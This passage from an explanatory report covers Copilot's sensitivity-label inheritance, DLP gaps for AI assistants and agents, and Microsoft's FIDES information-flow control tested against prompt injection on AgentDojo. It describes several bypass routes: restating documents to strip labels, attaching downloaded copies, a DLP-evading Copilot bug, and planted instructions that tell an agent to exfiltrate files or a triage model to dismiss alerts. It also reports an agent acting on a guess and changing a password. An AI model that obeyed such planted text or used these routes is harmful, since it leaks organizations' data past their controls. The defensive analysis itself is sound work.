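The rule applies in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook, and Microsoft has extended it to Copilot Cowork, an agent that works through long tasks across several apps. It also covers content from agents that companies build in Copilot Studio, where Microsoft supports labels only on sources in SharePoint, OneDrive and Dataverse, its business database. According to Collab365 Spaces' *Copilot-generated files now inherit sensitivity labels* (2026), Microsoft's July 1 release notes describe the same rule for files that Copilot generates, and Copilot warns the user if it can't apply the label.

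An inherited label replaces a lower one that a person chose, which Purview's other automatic rules don't do by default. Replacing the lower label makes sense because someone who labels an empty draft General doesn't know what Copilot will put in it. An inherited label never replaces a higher one.

If Copilot can't apply the inherited label, it doesn't add the text. Microsoft gives three examples: the destination file is read-only, the file is already encrypted and the user lacks permission to change its label, or the administrator hasn't published the label to that user, so it doesn't appear in their label menu. A company might publish Highly Confidential only to its legal department, for example. Blocking the text is safer than putting restricted text in an unrestricted file.

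The protection is weaker after that. The user can replace the inherited label, or remove it if the organization doesn't make labels mandatory.

### A report from three sources

Suppose the manager at the hypothetical company labels a Word draft General and asks Copilot to write a report on training costs in it. Copilot draws on a paper labeled Public, an internal memo labeled General, and the log of an earlier experiment, which an engineer pasted into a Word document and labeled Highly Confidential. When Copilot adds the text, it changes the draft's label to Highly Confidential.

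The result depends on details that the manager may never notice.

| Change to the example | What happens |
|---|---|
| The administrator hasn't published Highly Confidential to the manager | Copilot doesn't add the text |
| The manager may view the log but not copy from it | Copilot links to the log without summarizing it |
| The engineer chose who could open the log when she labeled it ("user-defined permissions") | Inheritance doesn't work, and the manager can't move the text into the report |
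| The log has Double Key Encryption, meant for the most sensitive data | Copilot can't read the log |
| The log has no label | The report stays General |
| Neither the log nor the memo has a label, and the draft has none | The report becomes Public |

The last row follows from the rule because only the paper has a label that Copilot can pass on. A report containing a restricted experiment would then be labeled as shareable, which is worse than having no label.

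Other exceptions let text through without its label. Microsoft acknowledges that Copilot doesn't recognize labels on Teams meetings and chats, or on data that plugins bring in from outside services. If someone encrypted a file separately from its label, Copilot Chat can return the text to a user who has the right to view it but not to copy it. An agent that answers questions in a Teams channel checks the permissions of the person who asked, but not those of others who can read the answer.

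Microsoft's descriptions are also inconsistent. According to its training module *Classify and protect Copilot content with sensitivity labels*, output in Word and Excel takes the label already on the open file, and Outlook users choose labels by hand. The main documentation, however, lists Outlook among the apps that inherit labels from sources. One of the two may be out of date, or they may cover different situations. Collab365 Spaces suggests generating a low-risk test file from labeled material and checking its label, which would settle the matter in a few minutes.

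### One restricted source raises everything

Copilot applies the highest label no matter how little it took from the file. If the report used only the log's opening paragraph, which summarized the public paper, it would still become Highly Confidential. This over-labeling can affect whole agents. According to Microsoft, agents made with the agent builder in Copilot Studio inherit the highest label among all their knowledge sources. The troubleshooting guide *Sensitivity Labels and Copilot Content Classification* describes how one Highly Confidential document raises the label of the entire agent, which rules that act on labels then restrict unexpectedly.

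Over-labeling also builds up when agents read each other's work. Suppose 1% of a company's files are Highly Confidential and each new report draws on five files. If the Highly Confidential files are spread at random, 4.9% of the reports will inherit that label. The label will then pass to 22% of reports that draw on five of these, and to 72% of the generation after that. Real projects reuse the same files, so the label would spread more slowly, but nothing lowers it automatically. A label that covers most files no longer helps anyone find the few that are sensitive, and it keeps colleagues from reading files they have good reason to read.

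A person could lower labels that are too high, but would have to read the reports first. Microsoft's FIDES design is a finer-grained alternative that tracks labels through each step an agent takes.

### An unlabeled source adds nothing

Copilot's output has no label if its sources have none, unless the app or a separate policy adds one, because Copilot doesn't assess how sensitive the sources are. Microsoft's *Define Sensitivity Label Inheritance Requirements for AI Outputs* warns that agents can turn labeled content into unlabeled files, and that a careless or malicious user could have an agent restate a document to get around controls. Microsoft's *Manage Sensitivity Labels for Agent Embedded File Content* calls a badly configured agent a "label-stripping mechanism". Neither document reports how often this happens.

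Default labels give Copilot a label to inherit from every file, but they make it impossible to tell a file that someone judged to be General from one that got that label by default. Microsoft warns that default and mandatory labels can lead to inaccurate labeling if users aren't trained, and that frequent prompts to choose a label frustrate people.

Practitioners disagree about defaults. In *You labelled your data. Now prove it means something* (Agder in the cloud, 2026), Åsne Holtklimpen reports that her earlier mention of defaults started a debate that also covered automatic classification, encryption and Copilot. She complains that organizations spend far more time configuring information protection than proving that it works. She recommends taking a document labeled Confidential and trying to use it, for example by sharing it with an outside partner.

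An inherited label can also stop people from considering which label is right. Copilot at Work's *Copilot for Microsoft 365* notes that Word doesn't prompt the user to choose a label if the document already has one. A default label could have the same effect on everything in the library.

Default labels might still suit research better than office work. A company knows before the agent starts that a project to halve training costs could produce something valuable, so it could create a library for the project with Highly Confidential as the default label. This would over-label the tutorials and failed runs, but it wouldn't depend on software recognizing the run that made the discovery. A default of General would be worse than no label, because it would make a discovery that nobody has read yet look harmless.

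### What happens to code, notebooks and logs

A library default works only on files that can carry a label. SharePoint can label Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, PDFs, sections of OneNote notebooks and, more recently, MP4 videos. An administrator has to turn on labeling, and then turn it on separately for PDFs, OneNote and video, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *SharePoint Online Expands Sensitivity Labels to OneNote and Video Files* (2026). Microsoft's list of supported types doesn't include source code, plain-text logs or the computational notebooks that research agents produce. (OneNote is a note-taking app, so its notebooks are something else.)

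At most two of the hypothetical agent's 136 files could carry a label in SharePoint in the ordinary way: the report, if the agent saved it as a Word document or PDF, and the results table, if the agent saved it as a spreadsheet. The other 134 include the script with the access key, the console output with the turbine specification, and the agent log.

Microsoft's software for Windows can label more types of file, but often only by encrypting them. In Microsoft's example, a user can put a General label without encryption on `sales.pdf` but not on `sales.txt`. The text file can only have a label that encrypts it, which also makes it read-only and changes its extension to `.ptxt`. For types with no built-in support, the software wraps the whole file in an encrypted container with the extension `.pfile`. Only authorized people can open the container, but the software doesn't enforce usage rights,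 so they can copy from the file once it's open.

Office 365 for IT Pros shows a PowerShell script after this encryption. SharePoint can store the wrapped script but can't decrypt it, so data-loss prevention can't inspect its contents. Nobody can run the script until someone unwraps it, so labeling the agent's scripts this way would protect them but also stop the agent from using them.

Microsoft's tools can label a PNG chart without encrypting it, but they can't label the Python script that drew it without encrypting the script. According to Microsoft's *Extend sensitivity labeling on Windows*, the Windows software can look inside `.txt`, `.xml` and `.csv` files, so it might find the phone number in run 17's console output, but it would have to encrypt the file to label it.

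The company could instead label the whole SharePoint site to control who can access it. But files in the site don't inherit its label, and Microsoft confirms that Copilot's output can't either. A Copilot summary of a log from a Highly Confidential site would start out with no label.

The inheritance rule may not cover every file that can carry a label. Cowork can create PDFs and images as well as documents and slide decks, but Microsoft describes inheritance only for new content in Word, PowerPoint and Outlook. The hypothetical company's agent isn't a Microsoft agent, and it reads chats from cloud storage and writes scripts without Copilot. Microsoft leaves each organization to decide how inheritance should work for agents whose data comes from outside Microsoft 365.

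### How the US government marks derived documents

US officials had rules for this problem long before AI could write reports. Under Executive Order 13526, paraphrasing, restating or incorporating classified information in a new document is derivative classification, and the person who does it must carry the markings forward. Anyone who uses several classified sources must also list them and keep the longest classification period among them. *Classified National Security Information* (2010), from the National Archives' Information Security Oversight Office, contains the detailed rules.

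As in the leaked cables, the highest paragraph marking sets the level of the whole document, much as a Highly Confidential source raises the label on Copilot's report. But each paragraph's marking reflects only that paragraph's level, according to CustomsMobile, which reprints the regulations as of February 2026. So an analyst who takes only unclassified paragraphs from a secret report can usually write an unclassified document. Copilot can't make that distinction because Purview has one label for the whole file. The closest equivalent is OneNote, where each section can have its own label.

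According to Microsoft, Purview's audit log records which files Copilot used and what labels they had. The report itself doesn't include this information, so a colleague who receives it can't see why it is restricted.

The executive order also allows a compilation of unclassified items to be classified if together they reveal a connection that meets the standards for classification and that no item reveals on its own.

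Combining sources can make information more sensitive, but a highest-label rule can't reflect this because it never assigns a label above the highest source label. Copilot at Work gives a hospital example with four levels, C1 to C4. A list of patients' names, ID numbers and rooms is C3. A list of medical conditions by patient ID is only C2, because nobody can connect it to a person without the first list. A document that combines them shows who has which illness and should be C4, but Copilot labels it C3.

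Copilot at Work recommends an automatic rule that applies C4 to any document containing both personal details and medical terms. The rule can raise an inherited label because Purview treats that label as automatic, not as a person's choice. If the hospital instead labeled one of the lists C4 in advance, every document that used only that list would be over-labeled.

This works because the hospital knows the dangerous combination in advance and software can recognize both parts. Neither is true for the hypothetical company. The agent's report combines a rule for choosing support chats, the results of run 31 and the cost of training the old model. If the company had labeled all three sources General, the report would also be General, although it is the only document that explains how to halve the cost. To write an automatic rule that catches the report, the company would have to know about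 the discovery before the agent made it. A rule could flag reports that mention both a training method and a large saving, but it would also flag many reports on methods that competitors already use.

### Who marks a document that AI wrote

Official guidance on AI and classified information is recent and mostly concerns what people put into AI systems. On March 30, 2026, ISOO (2026) prohibited agency staff from entering classified or controlled information into an AI system that connects to the internet, to infrastructure outside the agency's control, or to any environment not accredited for such material. It told agencies to follow the existing order and regulations and to update their own policies. The notice doesn't cover how to mark documents written by AI. The only 2025 notice on ISOO's list concerns exemptions from automatic declassification.

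The existing rules apply by default, and they assume a human author. Executive Order 13526 requires the document to identify the person who applied the derivative markings, and that person must be trained regularly. An analyst who asks an AI system for a two-page summary can presumably check it against the sources and mark it herself. Checking the work of a research agent that ran overnight on hundreds of files would take her much longer. If she accepts the highest label among the sources without reading them, she will miss any case where the combined information deserves a higher one.

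## Data-loss prevention rules for AI assistants and agents

Suppose the manager at the hypothetical company opens the training-cost report, which Copilot labeled Highly Confidential, and pastes a page into a public chatbot to shorten it. The label alone may not stop her, but a data-loss prevention (DLP) rule might. A DLP rule specifies a condition (such as "the text contains a payment card number"), where the software checks for it, and what the software does when it is met.

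Vendors developed these conditions for people, who mostly copy text. Agents often rewrite it, and some conditions survive rewriting much better than others.

### Four ways to match content

Pattern rules search for a format and often verify a checksum. For payment cards, the program starts from the right, doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. In the standard test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, which makes 30. One in ten random 16-digit numbers also passes. Programs often print measurements to 16 digits, so a research file with 5,000 of them would contain about 500 that pass. A good rule therefore also requires a valid card prefix and a nearby word such as "card".

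A pattern rule can still detect a card number after an agent rewrites the surrounding text, as long as the agent copies the digits. If the agent writes "she paid by Visa" instead, the rule has nothing to match, but the text no longer contains the number. Pattern rules fail when the number remains in another form, such as spelled out in words or encoded, like the email addresses that survived cleaning in the experiment by Xu, Wang and colleagues.

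Exact matching compares a document with a table of values the company already holds, such as customers' names and phone numbers. The software usually stores a hash (a scrambled code) of each value and checks whether anything in the document produces the same hash. Finding a name and a phone number from the same row is strong evidence of a match, so false alarms are rare. This method would find the customer's number in run 17's console output even if the agent rewrote everything around it. It would miss a description that identifies her without using any value in the table. It would also miss a discovery the agent made that afternoon, because the table contains only information the company already had.

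Fingerprinting finds copies of known documents. One common version hashes every sequence of a few consecutive words and counts how many sequences a new document shares with a protected one. Suppose the report describes the rule behind run 31 as "leave out any support chat that repeats an earlier question in the same week". Those 14 words make 12 three-word sequences. If an agent changes "week" to "month", 11 of the 12 still match. If it writes "drop chats when a customer has already asked the same thing within seven days", none of them match, although the new wording still reveals the rule.

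Fingerprints still help against careless copying. The company could fingerprint the few hundred support chats it gave the agent. Any console output that contained a whole chat, as run 17's did, would then match.

A trained classifier estimates how closely a text resembles labeled examples, so it depends least on exact wording and can still recognize a paraphrased contract. But a classifier trained on memos may not recognize the same idea written as four lines of code. The classifiers in the experiment by Jiang and colleagues lost up to about eight points on topics missing from their training data.

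### Where the rules run

Microsoft's *Close the gaps*, published in August 2026, describes three layers of DLP: on the device, in the browser and on the network. Purview also has rules for email, shared storage and Copilot.

| Place | What a rule can cover there |
|---|---|
| Device | USB drives, the clipboard, printing, uploads to websites |
| Browser | Prompts, uploads and forms in Microsoft's Edge for Business |
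| Network | Traffic from desktop apps and add-ins, and content that AI services send back |
| Email and shared storage | Messages, attachments and sharing with outsiders |
| Copilot prompt | Text that a person types |
| Copilot's sources | Labeled files and emails that it would use in an answer |

The layers overlap because each misses some data transfers. Software on a laptop can block a copy to a USB drive, which a network filter can't detect, but that software can't easily decrypt what an add-in sends to its own server.

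A rule can record a transfer, warn the user or block the transfer. Microsoft says Windows computers can be set to warn people who paste card numbers into ChatGPT but let them continue anyway. A warning works only if somebody reads it, and an unattended agent may stall at the warning or click through it, depending on how the agent interacts with the program.

Microsoft Purview recently gained device rules for file transfers over FTP and SFTP. *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026), a monthly post on Albert Hoitingh's blog, recommends only auditing these transfers at first, to measure the exposure before blocking anything.

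### Purview's rules for Copilot and Cowork

Purview can stop Copilot from answering a prompt that contains sensitive information, from searching the web to answer that prompt, or from using labeled files and emails in its answers. Microsoft (2026) planned to extend all three restrictions to Cowork, its agent for long tasks, with general release in October, and Hoitingh's November post describes Cowork as covered.

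The prompt rules work on unlabeled text because they scan what the user types for patterns that Microsoft calls sensitive information types. A company can add its own terms, so the hypothetical company could block every prompt that mentions Project Heron, its earlier effort to cut training costs. The rule would still miss prompts about run 31, which has no code name.

According to Hoitingh, an administrator has to choose between blocking the prompt and blocking the web search. Bertram (2026) explains in *Stop Copilot Web Searches from Leaking Sensitive Data* that blocking only the search lets Copilot answer from the company's own files. This is the better choice when the danger is sensitive data reaching an outside search engine, but it doesn't help if the company doesn't want Copilot to process the data at all.

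The rule for labeled files limits only what Copilot does. Bertram (2026), in the ATA Learning tutorial *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can open confidential board papers because someone added a project group to the library three years earlier. A DLP rule stops Copilot from summarizing the papers for her, but she can still open them and copy from them. According to Microsoft's documentation, a blocked file can also still appear in the answer's citations. This reveals little to the analyst, who can open the file anyway, but a title like "Run 31 halves training cost" would reveal the result to anyone she forwarded the answer to.

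When the rule blocks a file, Copilot tells the user that it left out relevant content because of company policy. Companies can now choose where the link in that message leads, according to *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026). A person can follow the link to ask for access, but an agent that uses the answer in its next step might continue with an incomplete summary.

According to the documentation, the label rule doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025. In the April 2026 version, the only stored files it covered were those in SharePoint and OneDrive. Microsoft planned to extend it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files in every location, including local drives, from mid-April, according to *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026). Microsoft revised the timeline again in June.

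Bertram also describes alternatives to a DLP rule, including a label setting called `BlockContentAnalysisServices`, which stops Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook from sending a file's content to Microsoft for analysis. It disables Copilot in those apps, but also automatic labeling and DLP warnings. Microsoft says the content remains available to Copilot Chat and in Teams. Bertram cites a test by the website Practical 365 as showing the same thing, but in that test Copilot Chat could only cite the document, not summarize it. A company that depends on this setting should run the test itself.

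Microsoft says a change to a data-loss prevention rule can take up to four hours to reach Copilot. In *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, Redmond (2026) found that some new rules took much longer in his tests. A team of agents could therefore finish a project before the rule meant to protect it takes effect.

In February, Underhill (2026) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that Microsoft had confirmed a fault that let Copilot Chat summarize emails labeled confidential despite active DLP rules. Microsoft first identified the fault on January 21. Windows Report's *New DLP Update Stops Copilot From Reading Sensitive Office Files* presents the extension of DLP rules to more storage locations as a response to the fault, but the extension covers Office documents and would not have prevented a fault involving emails.

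A daily test that asked Copilot to summarize a dummy email labeled confidential would have exposed the fault, which was not visible in the settings.

### Pasting into outside AI sites

Microsoft's endpoint DLP, the software on each device, checks the text on the clipboard when a user pastes it, but not the label on the source file. The Highly Confidential label on the manager's report therefore doesn't protect a page she copies from it. If the page contains no card number or other listed pattern, she can paste it into the chatbot. A tool that recorded which file the text came from could block the paste regardless of its content.

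*Fix Purview DLP Paste to Browser Blocks on AI Sites* (Bertram, 2026) quotes Microsoft's troubleshooting guide as saying that exact matching, trained classifiers and the built-in credential detectors never trigger on a paste, even if the administrator has configured them correctly. *Close the gaps* credits the device layer with the deepest classification of the three, including exact matching and fingerprinting, but the available methods depend on what the user is doing. For pastes, an administrator has to rely on simple patterns and keywords.

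This affects credentials as well as research methods. If an engineer pastes the agent's script into a chatbot to find a bug, the built-in credential detectors won't block the access key. The company would need to write its own pattern for the key's format and test it.

Rules can also fail because of a setting that looks right. An administrator who posts as Bosanac89 on Microsoft's forum found that Purview blocked file uploads to AI sites but allowed pastes to them. In the log, the pastes appeared under an "allow" rule that nobody at the company had written. Someone replied that paste rules don't use the general list of restricted websites and need a separate group of sites attached to the rule itself. Bertram gives the same explanation, citing Microsoft's documentation, and advises companies to approve a paste rule only after seeing a blocked paste in the log.

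Other vendors' products have similar problems. According to Broadcom's *DLP* support note, its paste monitoring missed pastes in Firefox because the browser didn't supply the web address, so a rule that required one never matched. Broadcom recommends dropping that requirement for Firefox, which presumably means checking pastes into harmless websites too.

Microsoft handles unsupported browsers by making people use Edge for AI sites. According to Microsoft, it can block protected AI apps in other browsers on managed computers, and since January 2026 Edge has been able to check files uploaded to outside AI apps. These controls don't cover code that an engineer retypes on her phone.

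### Unlabeled and uploaded files

Copilot's label rule can't match a file without a label. About 99% of the hypothetical agent's 136 files can't carry one, so Copilot could summarize them for anyone with access. NHI Mgmt Group reports a claim by the security company Cyera that about 40% of Microsoft 365 files fall outside label-based DLP, including source code, CSV files and screenshots. Cyera sells a product for this problem, so it has a commercial interest in the figure, but the file types it lists are plausible.

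Cyera judges each file by its content, whether or not it has a label. Its software rescans storage continuously, applies its own rules to unlabeled files, and lists the files that neither Purview nor its own rules protect, so a company can see the gaps. However, judging content brings back the errors that labels were supposed to avoid. The software still has to recognize that a results table is sensitive, and if a scan misses run 31, that run stays unprotected even if the coverage report looks complete.

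Microsoft also plans a Purview control that would exclude sensitive files and emails from Cowork's answers even if they have no label, with preview and general release both estimated for January 2027, according to WindowsForum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026). The control would apply to files that Purview has already classified as sensitive, so it might miss a file that an agent wrote a few minutes earlier and would miss one whose secret matches none of the rules. Hoitingh advises treating dates on Microsoft's roadmap as planning signals, which seems wise given the shifting timeline for the label rule.

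Files attached to prompts are another gap. According to Microsoft's documentation, DLP checks only the typed text, not uploaded files. An engineer who can't get Copilot to summarize a protected document could download it and attach the copy. *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (Information security and compliance, 2026) reported in December that Purview still didn't scan uploaded or linked files, although Microsoft had announced a preview of a feature that would. Most of the features announced at Microsoft's Ignite conference in November will enter preview in January.

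Microsoft also plans to improve its built-in patterns, which will change what existing rules match. Hoitingh recommends retesting the rules, since more precise patterns can still cause new blocks or gaps. *How to Test a File Against DLP Sensitive Information Types* (Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, 2026) describes a tool, introduced in preview early in the year, that lets administrators check a sample file against one or all of the patterns. Running it on a few console outputs and measurement files would quickly show how badly the card-number rule performs on research data.

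### When the agent sends the file

An agent usually sends data by running a command or calling an API rather than by pasting it. Microsoft's data-loss prevention software for devices supports Windows and macOS, but research agents often run on Linux servers. For those agents, a company would have to inspect network traffic or restrict where the server can connect.

Uploads by agents that operate a browser are harder to control, and a company shouldn't assume that rules for prompts and sources cover them. On Microsoft's question-and-answer site, a user asked whether Purview could stop Copilot from fetching a OneDrive file and uploading it to an outside site through its automated browser. The documents consulted for the answer described no such control, though one may exist. Microsoft's audit log records when a user starts a browser task in Cowork, which helps investigators after an upload.

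DLP has only recently begun to extend to agents on employees' own computers. Hoitingh calls these agents a new route for leaks and recommends deciding which ones to allow and which data must never leave through a prompt or a tool call. Microsoft can now discover 60 types of local agent, up from three, and has announced DLP for them. From mid-December, its device rules will also cover folders they have skipped until now, such as AppData, where Windows programs keep their own files (Microsoft, 2026).

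The company may also want rules for what an agent can read. According to Microsoft, one Purview rule keeps emails from outside senders out of Copilot's sources, because text from an untrusted sender could influence its answers. An email could, for example, contain hidden instructions for an agent to send a file somewhere.

### 890 alerts a day

Suppose the hypothetical company grows until its agents write 10,000 files a day, 100 of them sensitive. A classifier that performs as well as BERT did on the leaked cables would flag about 890 files. If each alert takes five minutes to read, reading them all would take about 74 hours, a day's work for more than nine people. About 67 of those hours would be spent on false alarms. Even the files from the nine agents the company started with would trigger about 109 alerts a day, or nine hours of work.

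The table compares ways to reduce the work. In the rows for the higher cutoff and for highest scores first, the classifier's scores are assumed to form two bell curves of equal width, one for sensitive files and one for harmless ones. In the row for AI triage, a second model is assumed to dismiss 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the real ones.

| Response | Alerts people read | Hours | Sensitive files caught | Missed |
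|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 886 | 74 | 87 | 13 |
| Higher cutoff (1% false-alarm rate) | 156 | 13 | 57 | 43 |
| Two people, highest scores first | 192 | 16 | 61 | 39 |
| Two people, alerts picked at random | 192 | 16 | 19 | 81 |
| AI triage, then people | 238 | 20 | 78 | 22 |

A higher cutoff saves the most time but more than triples the misses. In practice it can miss even more. The State Department's strict cutoff for exemptions caught only about a quarter of the exempt cables. The bell curves are probably too optimistic, because the best system from Zainab and colleagues made most of its mistakes with high confidence, so raising the cutoff would remove fewer false alarms than the table suggests.

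Ranking the alerts by score has nearly the same effect as raising the cutoff, except that the unread alerts stay on record for an investigator. Ranking by likely damage makes better use of the reviewers' time. A leaked key is urgent, but the company can revoke it, so software could alert its owner and leave reviewers more time for alerts about possible insights. However, someone has to estimate the damage from a file that nobody has read.

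AI triage looks best in the table because of the assumed error rates, but measured results are less encouraging. In Larooij and Graus's study, 44% of the sentences that a second opinion cleared were wrongly cleared. Those sentences were unusually subtle, and a model might do better at dismissing placeholder keys. A file can also contain instructions for the triage model to dismiss the alert. The company should therefore let the model reorder alerts at first, and let it close them only after people have checked a large sample of its dismissals.

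Blocking every flagged file until a person clears it prevents leaks while alerts await review. But with two reviewers, the queue would grow by nearly 700 files a day and reach about 3,500 after a working week. The agents need many of those files for their next steps and could fail at most tasks without them, as agents did under heavy redaction in Xia and Park's test.

Blocking by default only where files leave the project would take less staff time. If each of the company's 70-odd agents sends out two files a day, a report and a summary, people would have about 150 files to read. At ten minutes each, that is 25 hours of work, a third of the time the alerts would take. People would also read every outgoing file, including those the classifier would have missed. This approach doesn't check for exposure inside the project, such as an access key in a shared log. It also doesn't cover prompts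 to a model that runs on another company's servers, which are outgoing transfers too and far too numerous to read.

Sampling measures errors but prevents few of them. If reviewers record whether each alert they read was real, the company learns the precision of its rules. Hoitingh suggests reporting this kind of evidence to the board for alerts about risky insiders. Recall is much harder to measure, because only about 13 of the 9,100 unflagged files are sensitive. A random sample of 100 unflagged files would have a 13% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, reviewers would have to read about 2,100 files, which would take 105 hours at three minutes each.

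## Tracking labels inside an agent with Microsoft's FIDES

A company could avoid much of this reading if its software kept track of where each file's content came from. Information-flow control does this by labeling data when a tool reads it, carrying the label through every later step, and checking it before the agent sends anything out. The final text gets its label from the data that went into it, so nobody has to judge its wording.

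Copilot's label inheritance applies this idea once, when Copilot writes an office document. FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), a design from Microsoft researchers, applies it at every step an agent takes. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf et al., 2025) describes and tests the design. The software that runs the agent keeps track of the labels, so scripts and logs can be labeled as easily as Word files, at least until they leave that software.

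Microsoft researchers built FIDES mainly to defend against prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. FIDES therefore gives data a confidentiality label, which records who may read it, and an integrity label, which records whether it came from a trusted source.

### How labels combine

The labels form a lattice, which is a set with an order and a rule for combining any two members. The order determines where data may go. If public ⊑ secret, public data may flow into a secret file, but secret data may not flow into a public one. The combining rule is called the join, written ⊔, and it gives the lowest label that is at least as restrictive as both inputs:

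public ⊔ secret = secret

For a ranked list of labels, the join is simply the higher one, which is Copilot's rule. But a ranked list can't express that two files are equally sensitive and open to different people. A better label for that purpose is the set of people who may read the file. Fewer readers means a more restrictive label, and the join is the set of people who appear on both lists:

readers(new file) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)

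Suppose one file is open to Ana, Ben and Chen, and another to Ben, Chen and Dana. An agent reads both and writes a summary. Only Ben and Chen can read both files, so the summary's label is {Ben, Chen}.

| Where the agent tries to send the summary | Result |
|---|---|
| Email to Ben | Allowed |
| Folder open to Ben and Chen | Allowed |
| Folder open to Ana and Ben | Blocked, because Ana couldn't read the second file |
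| Message to Dana | Blocked, because Dana couldn't read the first file |

If both files had simply been marked Confidential, the summary would be Confidential too, and Ana could learn the second file's contents from it.

Integrity labels combine in the same cautious way, so anything made from both trusted and untrusted data is untrusted. FIDES attaches a confidentiality label and an integrity label to each piece of data and combines each type separately.

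### One task, step by step

Suppose the hypothetical company had built its research agent with FIDES. The agent first receives the manager's request, which FIDES treats as trusted and public by default. The public label is slightly wrong here, since a competitor would like to know what the company is trying to make cheaper, but the company can set a different one.

The agent then calls a tool that returns the old support chats with labels attached. A label can cover the whole result or a single field, so a chat's date might be open to all staff and its text only to the support and research teams. The text is also untrusted because customers wrote it.

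In a basic agent, this text would go straight into the context, which is all the input the language model gets when it chooses the next step. The context's label would rise to the join of its old label and the chats' labels. Every later action would carry the higher label, because the software can't determine which parts of the context the model used.

FIDES instead first compares the new text's label with the context's label. If the new text is more restricted, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, such as `#read_chats_0`, so the context's label does not change. The model can still pass the name to another tool, and the software then substitutes the stored text and its label.

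Before each tool call, ordinary program code checks the labels against a policy. Costa and colleagues give two basic rules. The agent may take an action with consequences, such as making a payment, only if the decision is based on trusted data. It may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read that channel is allowed to read the data. The same labels always produce the same result, no matter how persuasive the text in the files is.

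When the agent needs to know what a hidden text says, FIDES sends the text and a question to a separate model. That model has no tools, so an instruction planted in the text can't make it send or delete anything. FIDES stores the model's answer in a new variable, with a label at least as restrictive as the text's. The main model can restrict the answer to a fixed type, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The type becomes part of the label, and a policy can let the main model see a yes-or-no answer from a file that it may not read in full.

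In the researchers' example, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The main model queries the separate model about whether there is a request and reads the one-bit answer. If the answer is yes, a second query extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the agent passes to the calendar without reading its contents. The main model can also read a variable's full contents, but doing so raises the context's label.

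Fixed types work well against prompt injection because an attacker can't fit an instruction into a yes or a no, but they protect research secrets less well. If the main model asks whether leaving out repeated questions halves the training cost, the question contains the method, and a single yes confirms that it works. A series of small answers can also reveal a longer secret. The 36 random characters of a GitHub token have about 62 possible values each, so 215 yes-or-no answers are enough to spell out the token. A policy that allows such answers would need to limit their number and restrict the questions as well.

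Programs that the agent runs are another difficulty for research. FIDES labels a tool's result according to everything the tool might have read. That is a short list for a tool that fetches an email, but a tool that runs any script the agent writes could have read the whole disk. The company would have to confine each script to a few folders or label all forty runs at the level of the most restricted file within reach. (RAND's proposal for AI labs would track derived files in the operating system instead.)

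### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office-style tasks in four simulated environments: a workspace with email and files, a travel service, a bank, and the chat program Slack. To test security, they planted instructions in data the agent would read, assuming an attacker who knows the names of the agent's tools.

With the policy checks on, no attack succeeded against FIDES or against a basic agent that tracked labels without hiding anything, so the checks account for that result. With the checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. Twenty succeeded against the best defense without guarantees, which asks a model to remove unneeded tools before the task starts.

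FIDES contributes a way to keep the agent useful while the checks are on. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack, averaged over the four environments.

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, checks off | 84.3% | 84.0% |
| FIDES, checks off | 60.6% | 77.6% |
| Basic, checks on | 41.9% | 44.4% |
| FIDES, checks on | 50.0% | 60.8% |

With checks on, FIDES did 8 percentage points better than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points better with o1, relative gains of about a fifth and more than a third. With checks off, its extra machinery lowered performance by 6.3 points with o1 and by 23.7 points with GPT-4o, because the weaker model often confused variable names or failed to use the separate model. The paper's introduction gives only the o1 figure. A company deciding whether to adopt the whole package would compare the first row of the table with the last. The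 drop between them is about 34 points with GPT-4o and 23 with o1.

One exception to the averages was travel tasks with GPT-4o, where the basic agent with checks completed 73% and FIDES completed 41%. Most travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted text, so hiding the text made the work harder and had no benefit.

FIDES failed many tasks because its policy worked as intended. Some banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the checks forbid. Hiding data also led the agent to guess. In one task, it was supposed to change a password if a transaction looked suspicious. It couldn't see the transactions' descriptions, so it judged one suspicious by its amount alone and changed the password. The benchmark counted this as a success.

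OpenAI has since replaced both models, so the 2025 scores are weak evidence of how well a current model would cope with variables. The tasks are also very different from research, since none involves running experiments or writing up a discovery. The tested version lacked the two features that would matter most for keeping research secret. It left out fixed-type answers, which the researchers found unnecessary for most of the tasks, and it hid data only if the data was untrusted, never because it was confidential.

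### A policy written against attackers

The confidentiality rule in the test was also weaker than the basic one. The agent could send an email or chat message if the recipients were allowed to read the content, or if it had decided to send the message in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues reason that a release allowed only by the second condition is probably intentional, because no outsider could have caused it. Security researchers call this robust declassification.

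That is reasonable when a user has just asked the agent to send a particular file to a particular person, but much less so when an agent works overnight on its own plan. The hypothetical agent's context stays trusted because the company code and notes it reads are trusted, and FIDES keeps the customers' untrusted chats in variables. Under this policy, the agent could therefore email the chats, or the rule behind run 31, to anyone it mistakenly thought should have them.

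Microsoft's newer examples take both approaches. Its *Information-flow control*, a post about connecting labels to real products, includes a sample rule for Teams messages that approves anything the agent decided to send in a trusted context. The post also warns that a model can do by mistake whatever a user's prompt could make it do. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced FIDES as an experimental part of the company's toolkit for building agents. In its sample code, the tool that posts public comments refuses private content even in a trusted context, which is the kind of rule a research lab would want.

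### Label creep

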